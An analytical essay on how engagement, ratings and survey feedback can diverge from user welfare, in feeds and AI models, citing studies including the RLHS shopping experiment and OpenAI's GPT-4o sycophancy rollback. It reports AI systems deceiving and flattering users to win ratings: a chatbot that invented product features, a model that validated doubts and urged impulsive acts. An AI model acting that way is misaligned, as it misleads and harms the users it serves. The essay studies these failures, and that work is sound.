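Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could harm them by trying to increase viewing time. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

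The model divides a user, who watches one video after another, into an impulsive part and a deliberate part. If a video appeals to the impulsive part, she goes straight on to the next; otherwise, the deliberate part decides whether to continue. The deliberate part also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly foresees how impulse will affect the session.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The probability that a video appeals to the impulsive part, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness" |
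| q | The probability, after each video, that the deliberate part still has something to gain from another |
| v | The average value of a video to the deliberate part while it is still benefiting |
| W | The value of what she would otherwise have done in the time one video takes |

A session has two stretches. In the first, the deliberate part is still benefiting. This stretch lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each one leaves her better off by v − W. The second begins when the deliberate part has had enough. She watches one more video with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) videos on average. The deliberate part gains nothing from these, and each costs her W. So

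average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the deliberate part doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

Suppose an average video is worth 1.5 to Marta, and her time is worth 1 per video.

| Feed | p | q | Videos per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
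| Fairly moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of 14 videos, so the platform can't tell them apart by session length, but Marta gets seven times as much welfare from one as from the other. If the platform keeps making the first feed more moreish, her sessions will grow from 10 videos to 15, and then she will quit. Just before she quits, when her sessions are longest, her welfare is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness changes.

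More tempting videos may also be better ones. Suppose a video's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + p, while q stays at 0.9. Marta's welfare then rises from 5 to a peak of about 9.7, when she watches about 12 videos a session. But her sessions are longest at about 24 videos, where her welfare is again zero. A platform that kept increasing her viewing time would help her at first but eventually leave her worse off than when it started.

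Marta's sessions can also grow because the videos are slow to deliver what she came for. If she wants to fix a tap, a ten-part series will keep her watching longer than one good video. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, the engaging content must either be more moreish or hold her interest longer while giving her less per item. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising viewing time comes close to maximising welfare. Viewing time may therefore be a good guide to welfare on a lecture site but a bad one on a feed of celebrity gossip.

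Return visits are better evidence than session length in this model, because the deliberate part decides whether to visit. If a change to the feed makes sessions longer but fewer people visit, the extra viewing probably comes from impulse. Still, Marta would return to any feed in the table that gave her more than zero, so her visits can't show whether she gained 1 or 7. She may also start watching without a deliberate decision, for instance when a friend sends her a video.

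The model's "welfare" counts only what the deliberate part values, so it differs from total utility. A joke that makes Marta laugh after the deliberate part has had enough adds nothing to it. If impulse is mostly wanting without liking, this omission matters little. If she enjoys those last videos, the model makes her evening look worse than it felt. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate part's preferences as the user's real ones. Bernheim would want evidence for that before favoring what Marta prefers at breakfast over what she prefers at midnight.

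### A choice doesn't show how much someone gains

Engagement can mislead a platform even when users never act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a user who sees two items on each visit and takes the one she values more, or neither. The platform observes whether she took something, but not how much she valued it. Everyone quite likes the popular items, while most users find niche items boring and a few love them.

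If those few are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing everyone two popular items every time. It then never finds out who would have loved the niche ones. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one popular item and one niche item, and stops showing the niche item if the user's choices suggest she isn't a fan. The table shows the effect of switching to that policy. A platform with a discount factor of 0.9 gives each visit 90 percent of the weight of the one before, so a higher factor gives future visits more weight.

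| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in user utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

The gain of more than 50 percent depends heavily on one assumption. The model makes a niche item worth zero on average across all users, so the rarer its fans are, the more it must be worth to each of them. If one user in a hundred is a fan, the item is worth 99 to that user, while a popular item is worth 1 to everyone. These few fans get nearly all the extra utility, and most users gain nothing. Besbes and colleagues also found large gains in utility for small losses of engagement when they simulated other distributions of tastes, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

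A count of clicks, like the utility that Hicks and Samuelson inferred from purchases, can't measure how much better one option is than another. If Marta clicks on one film she finds tolerable and another that she will talk about for years, the platform records one click for each.

### What people say about the tweets they are shown

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what users say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from, and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

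The table shows how the algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Felt happy | +0.12 |
| Felt angry | +0.27 |
| Felt sad | +0.09 |
| Felt anxious | +0.12 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets. By that measure, users clearly preferred the algorithm's selection. But their stated preference for it was only very slight, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it.

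The answers about feelings are closer to experienced utility. The algorithm's tweets made people both happier and angrier, so whether the experience was better overall depends on how much weight anger should get. Wanting to see a tweet is also different from enjoying it. Marta might want to read about a war in a country where she has friends, even though every report makes her sad.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person most wanted from the twenty or so they had rated. These tweets made people happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's did. They also contained less political hostility, but mainly because fewer came from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People may want to see tweets from more courteous opponents than they found in that small sample, half of which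 Twitter had picked for engagement. A real platform could search millions of tweets for them.

The study captured a single moment for each person, and rating twenty tweets in a survey isn't much like scrolling. Still, the study is good evidence that ranking by engagement and ranking by stated preference can select different tweets for the same reader.

### Leaving the feed, or changing it

Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people induced to stop using social media didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier. We would expect them to feel worse if they had gained a great deal from it. In the paper's model, a platform that pushes moreishness as far as it can leaves its users with no net gain, which can explain why they might lose nothing by stopping.

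The model has more trouble explaining people who became happier without social media. In the model, nobody opens an app that makes her worse off on average, because the deliberate part of the user foresees what will happen. These people must therefore either be misjudging social media or using it for some purpose other than happiness, such as keeping up with friends who are all there. The second group might reasonably go back even after learning that they had felt better away.

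A newer experiment changed people's feeds instead of taking them away. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 9,386 people install a browser extension that altered what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American presidential election. Five versions promoted content such as credible news or posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

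Averaged over the five versions, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and their general well-being didn't change measurably. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell a little, by about 0.03 standard deviations.

On average, users spent longer on X with the new feeds but reported worse experiences in the survey, so usage figures alone would have suggested the wrong preference if the survey answers are a better guide. Because these are averages, the users who spent longer on X may not be the ones who had worse experiences. The changes were also tiny, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Stray and colleagues chose the content with language models that classified posts, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen if a platform ranked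 posts by users' own answers.

### Ranking by survey answers

Some platforms now do that. Since few users answer surveys, engineers train a model on the answers they have and use it to predict what any user would say about any video. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for Facebook's feed of short videos. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3 percent of the good matches identified by Meta's earlier rules, compared with 63.2 percent of those identified by the survey-trained model.

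Meta then used the predictions to promote some videos and demote others, and tested the change on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings became 5.4 percent more common, low ones became 6.84 percent less common, and total engagement also rose by 5.2 percent. But Meta measured success partly by answers to the same question whose answers it had trained the model to predict, and a video can match someone's interests without being pleasant to watch or worth staying up for.

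The choice of survey question matters a great deal. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. It tested whether the answers to each question helped predict if a user would come back the next day, after controlling for the user's past behaviour.

| Information used | Correct predictions of next-day return |
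|---|---|
| Past behaviour and other background data only | 78.0% |
| With "How likely or unlikely are you to return" for more posts like this | 83.0% |
| With "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| With "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |

The question that worked best asks people to forecast their own behaviour, so it measures expected decision utility. The question about whether the video was worth their time is closer to a judgement of the experience, and it added nothing. A company that picks its survey question by how well it predicts return visits will therefore tend to pick one about future choices, and ranking by surveys won't necessarily help it serve experienced or remembered utility.

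This result also fits poorly with Kleinberg's model. "Worth your time" is almost exactly a question about whether v is greater than W, which in the model should influence whether the deliberate part of a person comes back. One video may be too small a part of a person's experience to matter, although the question about returning was also about one video and did help. Perhaps people return largely out of habit and know that they will.

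In a 14-day experiment, Bakhshi and colleagues ranked videos using predicted answers to the question about returning. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03 percent, but users reported content 1.36 percent less often and marked videos "not interested" 2.6 percent less often. *USM* (2024) describes similar effects after the launch of another survey-trained model. Reports fell by 1.75 percent, dislikes by 2.57 percent and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06 percent. These systems seem to spare people some unpleasant moments, which a platform that measured only return visits would hardly have noticed.

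### Rating a whole session

A survey after each video can miss a problem with the session as a whole. Marta might truthfully say that each of forty videos was worth her time and still think that forty were too many. A survey about the whole session would let her say so, but her answer would depend more on memory.

Research on web search suggests that the end of a session has extra influence on users' satisfaction with it. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a laboratory study in which people carried out complex search tasks that took several queries. Their satisfaction with a session was most closely related to the last query. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) describes later work in which measures that gave more weight to recent queries matched users' satisfaction best.

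This looks like the "end" half of the peak-end rule, but people often stop searching because they have found the answer, which isn't why pain or a film ends. The last query may therefore matter because it succeeded or failed. Marta has no such goal when she scrolls her feed, and the last video may only be the one playing when she fell asleep. So the findings about search don't show that she would judge her feed by its final minutes.

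If she did, one use of session surveys would become less reliable. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking how satisfaction changes with session length. If it rises at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. They assume that the survey roughly measures what the user gained from the whole session. But a rating from memory doesn't add up every moment, and in their model the worthless videos come at the end. Marta might give a low rating to a session with an excellent first hour, and the platform would overestimate the harm done by the last ten minutes.

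### Asking about regret

Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with how much they actually spend. On the very moreish feed in the earlier example, Marta wants to watch 10 videos and watches 14, so she regrets four. The difference equals p/(1 − p), so the platform can estimate how moreish its content is without knowing how much she values it.

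Regret is therefore useful for diagnosis, but minimising it is a poor goal. Marta would have no regrets if she never opened the feed. Where more tempting videos are also better, she is best off watching about two more than she intended. Removing every temptation would eliminate those two regretted videos but cut her welfare from 9.7 to 5.

Her answer will also depend on when someone asks. At breakfast on a working day she regretted the ninety minutes of videos, but on a free Saturday she might say they were fine. A platform that asked at both times would at least learn how much of her regret was about the videos and how much was about having to get up early.

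## Which of the three does feedback to AI assistants capture?

Developers of AI assistants also learn from their users, but they rely more on people's judgements of answers than on viewing time. People usually rate an answer just after reading it, before they have acted on it. If Marta asks how to confront her landlord, she can tell at once whether the advice is clear and sympathetic, but she won't know whether it works until she has spoken to him.

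### How ratings and comparisons train an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT. Engineers first train a language model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

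People can't score every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model to predict their judgements. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The second model, called a reward model or preference model, gives each answer a score, r. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the standard formula for fitting these scores to the raters' picks:

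probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that 73 percent of raters will prefer A. A lead of two points raises this to 88 percent. A large gap therefore means that raters agree about which answer is better, but they might all think it only slightly better. If nearly everyone mildly prefers an answer that opens with a compliment, that answer will get a high score.

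A user's choice between two answers is evidence of the decision utility of the answers themselves, not of what happens when someone follows them. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat combines a fresh memory of the chat with a forecast of how useful the advice will be. If Marta only wanted company, her rating covers most of what she came for, because that was the chat itself. If she wanted to settle a dispute with her landlord, most of the value would come after she had rated the chat.

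Developers can also ask users to rate each answer or the whole conversation. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, favour rating each answer, because a few important answers may dominate the final experience and an overall rating can't identify them. The first reason resembles the peak-end rule, which they didn't test. They tested whether a language model could predict the scores that 90 people had given to 6,474 answers while planning meals, gifts, trips and courses of study.

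A model's predictions correlated at only 0.19 with the real scores when it had no information about a person's past ratings, and at 0.36 when it had a summary of them. Developers who use a model's predictions in place of a user's own ratings therefore introduce a good deal of error, beyond whatever the ratings themselves fail to capture.

### Four weeks with a friendly assistant

Ratings can also change as people get used to an assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults for a four-week experiment. Each participant talked to one version of the same language model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

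The versions differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed personal experiences and showed an interest in the user, while a relationship-avoiding one was cold and formal. Kirk and colleagues produced these differences with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity. They could vary its strength from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and users couldn't change the model's manner by talking to it.

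Participants were randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy. After each conversation they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model had been. Every Friday they also rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a feeling the researchers call separation distress.

The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking versions scored than the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

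| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Engaging, average over the month | +7.4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | +5.4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

A developer who compared the warm and cold versions after one conversation would have overestimated the warm versions' eventual lead in engagingness almost threefold. The lead shrank because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19.

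Participants gave these ratings after each conversation, so the ratings measure fresh memories, not instant utility. People who discussed emotional topics also recorded their mood immediately before and after each chat, which comes closer to measuring the experience itself. The warm versions left them in a slightly better mood than the cold ones, by 2.5 points. This benefit also shrank over the month, so the conversations themselves probably became less pleasant, and people didn't just judge them more harshly.

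Separation distress, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model, so it may partly reflect sadness about losing it. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the AI, especially by the warmer versions.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this pattern as wanting without liking. They measured wanting by separation distress and liking by a combination of the engaging and likeable ratings, then checked whether each rose or fell for each participant.

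| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They say that the 23 percent of people whose wanting rose while their liking fell showed signals of dependency. That figure should be read with caution because it includes people who talked to the cold versions and counts any rise or fall, however small. If wanting and liking had changed independently, about 28 percent would have been in that group, so the two moved together more often than chance would predict.

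Comparing the warm and cold versions gives better evidence. The pattern was roughly four percentage points more common among people who talked to a warm version than among those who talked to a cold one, or about one extra person in every 23. The difference was one extra person in 11 when Kirk and colleagues compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cold one. This suggests that warmth does cause wanting and liking to diverge for some users, though for far fewer than 23 percent.

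Sadness at the end of a week is also an imperfect measure of wanting, because people may be sad to lose something they simply enjoy. Participants had a fixed schedule of paid sessions, so they couldn't use the model more to show that they wanted more of it.

Kirk and colleagues did include one test of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants learned that the researchers were shutting down the servers, and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. 44 percent said goodbye, even though the extra time was unpaid. But the warm versions as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

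Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. The difference between the warm and cold versions' effects on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference for social health was 0.04, which could have been due to chance. The confidence intervals for both measures are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects over a month, but not effects that take longer to appear or serious harm to a few people.

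The topic made more difference than the warmth. People who discussed emotional matters found their first conversations more engaging and likeable than those who discussed policy, but ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. First-day ratings would therefore have favoured the conversations that were slightly less beneficial.

People liked a moderately warm version, at a strength of 0.5, more than the warmest one, and became more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own model at a strength of 0.28. Ordinary assistants were therefore on the warm side of the range, but less warm than people liked best.

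### Rating advice before and after its outcome

An assistant that gives advice creates a different problem, because the person rating it may not know yet whether the advice is any good. Liang and colleagues express this as a contrast between two values. Both start from the user's utility, which is the sum of everything she gains or loses after the conversation, with later gains and losses counting for less. In both, the user acts on what she believes when the conversation ends. The difference is in who estimates the facts:

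foresight value = her expected utility if the facts are as she now believes

hindsight value = her expected utility if the facts are as a separate model of the world predicts

Suppose an assistant tells Marta that a television has the 8K picture she needs, and she buys it. She gains 1 if the claim is true and loses 1 if it is false. After the conversation she is 90 percent sure the claim is true, so the foresight value of buying the television is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the true probability is only 20 percent, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6.

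The assistant can raise the first figure by sounding more confident, without making Marta better off. The second figure changes only if she does something different. This helps even if the separate model isn't perfectly accurate. That model predicts without seeing what the assistant told Marta, so the assistant can't improve its score by misleading her.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated shop. A customer needed a product with a particular feature and had three options, but only the chatbot could see the products' features. Buying nothing gave the customer a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature gave −1. For a product that had the feature, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

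During training, a larger language model played the customer and judged which of two chatbots had given better service. In one condition it judged them straight after the conversation, and in the other it was first told whether the product it had bought met its needs. The table gives the results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
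|---|---|---|
| Before learning the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After learning the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback got nearly perfect ratings, yet its customers would have been better off buying nothing. Their satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In one exchange, it recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K, although the information it had didn't include that set's resolution.

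Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots with 200 people. Each person had a shopping task, talked to one chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
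| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings were not significantly related to how well they had done.

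This was a favourable test for hindsight. The experimenters told people what to want, nobody spent their own money, and they learned the truth within minutes. The chatbots were also small models by today's standards. In training, a language model stood in for the customers, though Liang and colleagues checked its judgements against those of real people. In each of ten scenarios, it picked the same shop as most of the 30 people they asked. But the low correlations that Wang and colleagues found suggest that a majority's preference is easier to predict than one person's.

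The gap between immediate ratings and hindsight judgements also depends on what the user can check before rating. If Marta asks for a spreadsheet formula, she can try it before she rates the answer, so her rating is already close to a hindsight judgement. The gap should be widest for advice on health, money or relationships, where results come late and are hard to trace to one conversation.

### A verdict on the advice or a memory of the chat

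The second rating in the shopping study reflects customers' opinion of the advice, not remembered utility, even though they gave it after the event. Finding out whether the television had 8K changed that opinion, but not how the conversation had felt. A customer could sensibly say both that she had enjoyed talking to the chatbot and that it had misled her.

A rating of remembered utility doesn't become a hindsight judgement just because it is given later. The students in the spring-break study rated their trips four weeks afterwards, but they were still reporting how much they had enjoyed them. An assistant would ask Marta how pleasant the conversation was to learn her remembered utility, and whether she is glad she followed the advice to learn her hindsight judgement. If it asks only how satisfied she is, she could be answering either question.

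A hindsight judgement can be wrong too. In one of Liang's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer bought the $950 model. Because it had the racks and she never heard about the cheaper one, her feedback would include no complaint.

Luck also affects how users judge advice in hindsight. Suppose Marta's assistant recommends a repair that works four times in five, and hers fails. She may call it bad advice, although it was the best available. Liang's hindsight value avoids this problem because it averages over the possible outcomes, but Marta sees only one of them. A developer with ratings from thousands of users can average out much of the luck, as long as unlucky users are no more likely than others to respond.

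The developer also has to decide how long to wait before collecting feedback. Liang and colleagues prove that if each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, the outcomes after step N can account for at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two assistants. With γ = 0.9, that fraction is 31 percent after 10 steps and 0.5 percent after 50. With γ = 0.99, it is 60 percent after 50 steps. A user could judge a film the next morning but might need years to judge a change of career, and the developer would have replaced the model by then.

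That delay is the main practical reason to simulate outcomes instead of waiting for them. The shopping study suggests that even a fairly rough simulation can help. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model to predict the outcomes, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger model and −0.71 for immediate feedback. But simulating whether a television has 8K is much easier than simulating how Marta's landlord will react.

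### Thumbs-up ratings in real conversations

Real users also approve of conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of "disempowerment" in conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They define disempowerment as having false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values.

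A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had a language model flag conversations in which, for example, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that she was under surveillance, declared her partner a narcissist, or wrote romantic messages for her to send verbatim. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe problem was a potential for distorted beliefs about reality, which appeared in 0.076 percent. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent.

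Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The ratings differed when the transcript showed that the harm had actually happened. Some users sent a message the assistant had written, then came back to say things like "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". Ratings were well below average for conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or that their value judgements had been distorted. But ratings were still above average where users had come to believe something false.

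This fits the shopping study, where approval also dropped once people learned how things had turned out. It also shows that hindsight feedback is limited by what users find out. If Marta sends her friend an angry message that the assistant wrote, she may realize it was a mistake when the friend stops replying. But if the assistant convinces her that the friend was always manipulating her, she may never learn otherwise, and she could stay grateful for what it told her. Liang and colleagues told their buyers the truth about the products, but nobody does that for most users.

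The low ratings after regret are weaker evidence than they appear, because Sharma and colleagues often identified these cases by the users' expressions of regret. Someone who tells an assistant "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The high ratings of flagged conversations don't have this problem, but they come only from people who chose to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also note that some people may have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant, in which case their approval isn't just short-sighted.

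A model trained on people's preferences doesn't necessarily learn the bias found in thumbs-up data. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts, such as requests to be told what to do, that were designed to elicit disempowering answers. For each prompt they generated 32 answers and had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick among them. Its picks were about as disempowering as the answers overall, so it didn't reproduce the bias, but it didn't protect users either.

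### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they aim for

An assistant can become noticeably more sycophantic when its training includes thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI found after it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

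The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

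OpenAI collected more user feedback before the release by trying the update on a small number of users, but this didn't reveal the problem. The users seemed to like the update, while some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' reactions look good.

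Warmth may carry some of the same risk. On standard questions about sycophancy, Kirk and colleagues' model had a sycophancy score of 37 percent at its coldest setting and 89 percent at its warmest, though both settings were more extreme than any in the four-week experiment. A developer who makes an assistant friendlier because users rate it higher may therefore also make it more willing to agree with them.

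In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. "Long-term user satisfaction" could mean several things. OpenAI could ask people a month later how much they had enjoyed using ChatGPT, whether its advice had turned out well, or how satisfied they were with their lives. It could also infer satisfaction from whether they kept coming back. Kirk's participants grew more attached to their model as they felt less understood by it, so measuring return visits could lead to a very different conclusion from the other measures.

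*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's aims and which the company uses in training, treats reliance on the assistant as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so the assistant can simply give it to her. It is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills.

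This standard is closest to the informed preferences that behavioural economists hope to recover, and it has the same weakness, since a person may reflect carefully and still not reach a single answer. It differs from experienced, remembered and decision utility. It isn't a hindsight judgement either, because a person can reflect on how she relies on an assistant before she knows how things will turn out. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the document.

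Thumbs-up ratings reveal little about whether an assistant meets this standard. Suppose Marta has her assistant translate a Lisbon plumber's invoice and then a friendly message from one of her old neighbours there. On reflection, she would probably be happy to rely on it for the invoice. She might feel differently about the message, because she is taking Portuguese lessons to talk to those neighbours herself. But both translations are quick and accurate, so she gives each a thumbs-up.

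## What should an assistant do when the three disagree?

With better feedback, an assistant would know more about what Marta feels, remembers and chooses, but the three could still conflict. Suppose her assistant knows all three and can arrange one of three evenings, each an hour long. The table shows how she feels in each ten-minute block, from 0 (neutral) to 10 (blissful), and how often she chooses each evening herself.

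| Evening | Feelings, block by block | Total | Peak-end average | Nights she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet reading | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 30 | 5 | 1 in 10 |
| Slow film with a great ending | 1, 1, 2, 3, 9, 8 | 24 | 8.5 | 2 in 10 |
| Video feed | 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 16 | 3 | 7 in 10 |

If the assistant serves her lived experience, it should suggest the book. If it serves her memory, and her memory follows the peak-end rule, it should suggest the film. If it serves her choices, it should open the feed, which has the best first ten minutes and the worst last half hour.

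The conflict between experience and memory depends on the peak-end rule. In studies of everyday life, the average of all the moments predicted people's memories about as well as that rule did, and here the averages are 5 for the book, 4 for the film and 2.7 for the feed. Marta might therefore remember the reading as the best evening. Her choices would still conflict with both her experience and her memory, because she chooses the feed, which comes last on every other measure.

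Suppose she listens to music for ten minutes after the film, at a pleasant 4. Her total rises from 24 to 28, but her peak-end average falls from 8.5 to (9 + 4) / 2, or 6.5. The music improves her evening by the axioms for adding up moments, but the peak-end rule predicts that she will remember the evening less fondly.

The average is 4 with or without the music, so the prediction of a worse memory depends entirely on endings having special weight. Mah and Bernstein found no such effect for small gifts, and they cite other work that found little or none for pleasant meals. But they describe a 2001 study by Diener, Wirtz and Oishi in which people rated an invented life that ended at a happy time as better than the same life with five extra years that were pleasant but less happy. Those people were judging a stranger's whole life from a description, which is very different from remembering a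 film. Overall, this evidence gives Marta's assistant little reason to withhold the music.

The music also makes the evening longer, so the assistant should compare evenings of the same length. Ten more minutes of reading would bring the book's total to 35.

### What each target rewards when a system pursues it hard

An assistant choosing among three ordinary evenings can't do much damage. But an assistant that searches thousands of possible evenings, or designs its own, will find whatever scores highest on its target, including evenings that score well for bad reasons.

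| Target | Feelings, block by block | Total | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Experience | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, every night | 30 | 5 |
| Memory | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 9 | 9 | 9 |

If Marta chooses an evening's viewing by its first few minutes and then keeps watching on impulse, a system that serves her choices gains nothing by improving the other fifty minutes. It gains more from alerts, automatic play and anything else that makes the feed harder to resist. Pursuing this target far enough means encouraging compulsive viewing, whether or not she likes what she is watching.

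A system that serves memory would score better by staging a peak and an ending. It could even raise its score by stopping the film after fifty minutes, when Marta's enjoyment is at 9. The peak-end average would rise from 8.5 to 9, but the total would fall from 24 to 16 because Marta would miss ten minutes she would have enjoyed at 8. Kahneman and colleagues also note that how quickly an experience improves or deteriorates affects how people evaluate it, so a designer might gain by making the beginning worse. Their cold-water experiment shows that a staged improvement can lead people to choose more pain.

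An assistant that serves experienced utility will favour steady comfort. The film scores 13 points below the book over its first four blocks and only 7 points above it over the last two, so Marta would never see it. A total that covers years would in principle include the rewards of difficult things, such as talking to her neighbours in Portuguese, but those rewards are distant and uncertain, while the boredom of tonight's lesson is easy to record. This is the mildest of the three failures because Marta at least enjoys her evenings, but she could end up never finishing anything hard.

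### Liking, wanting and approving

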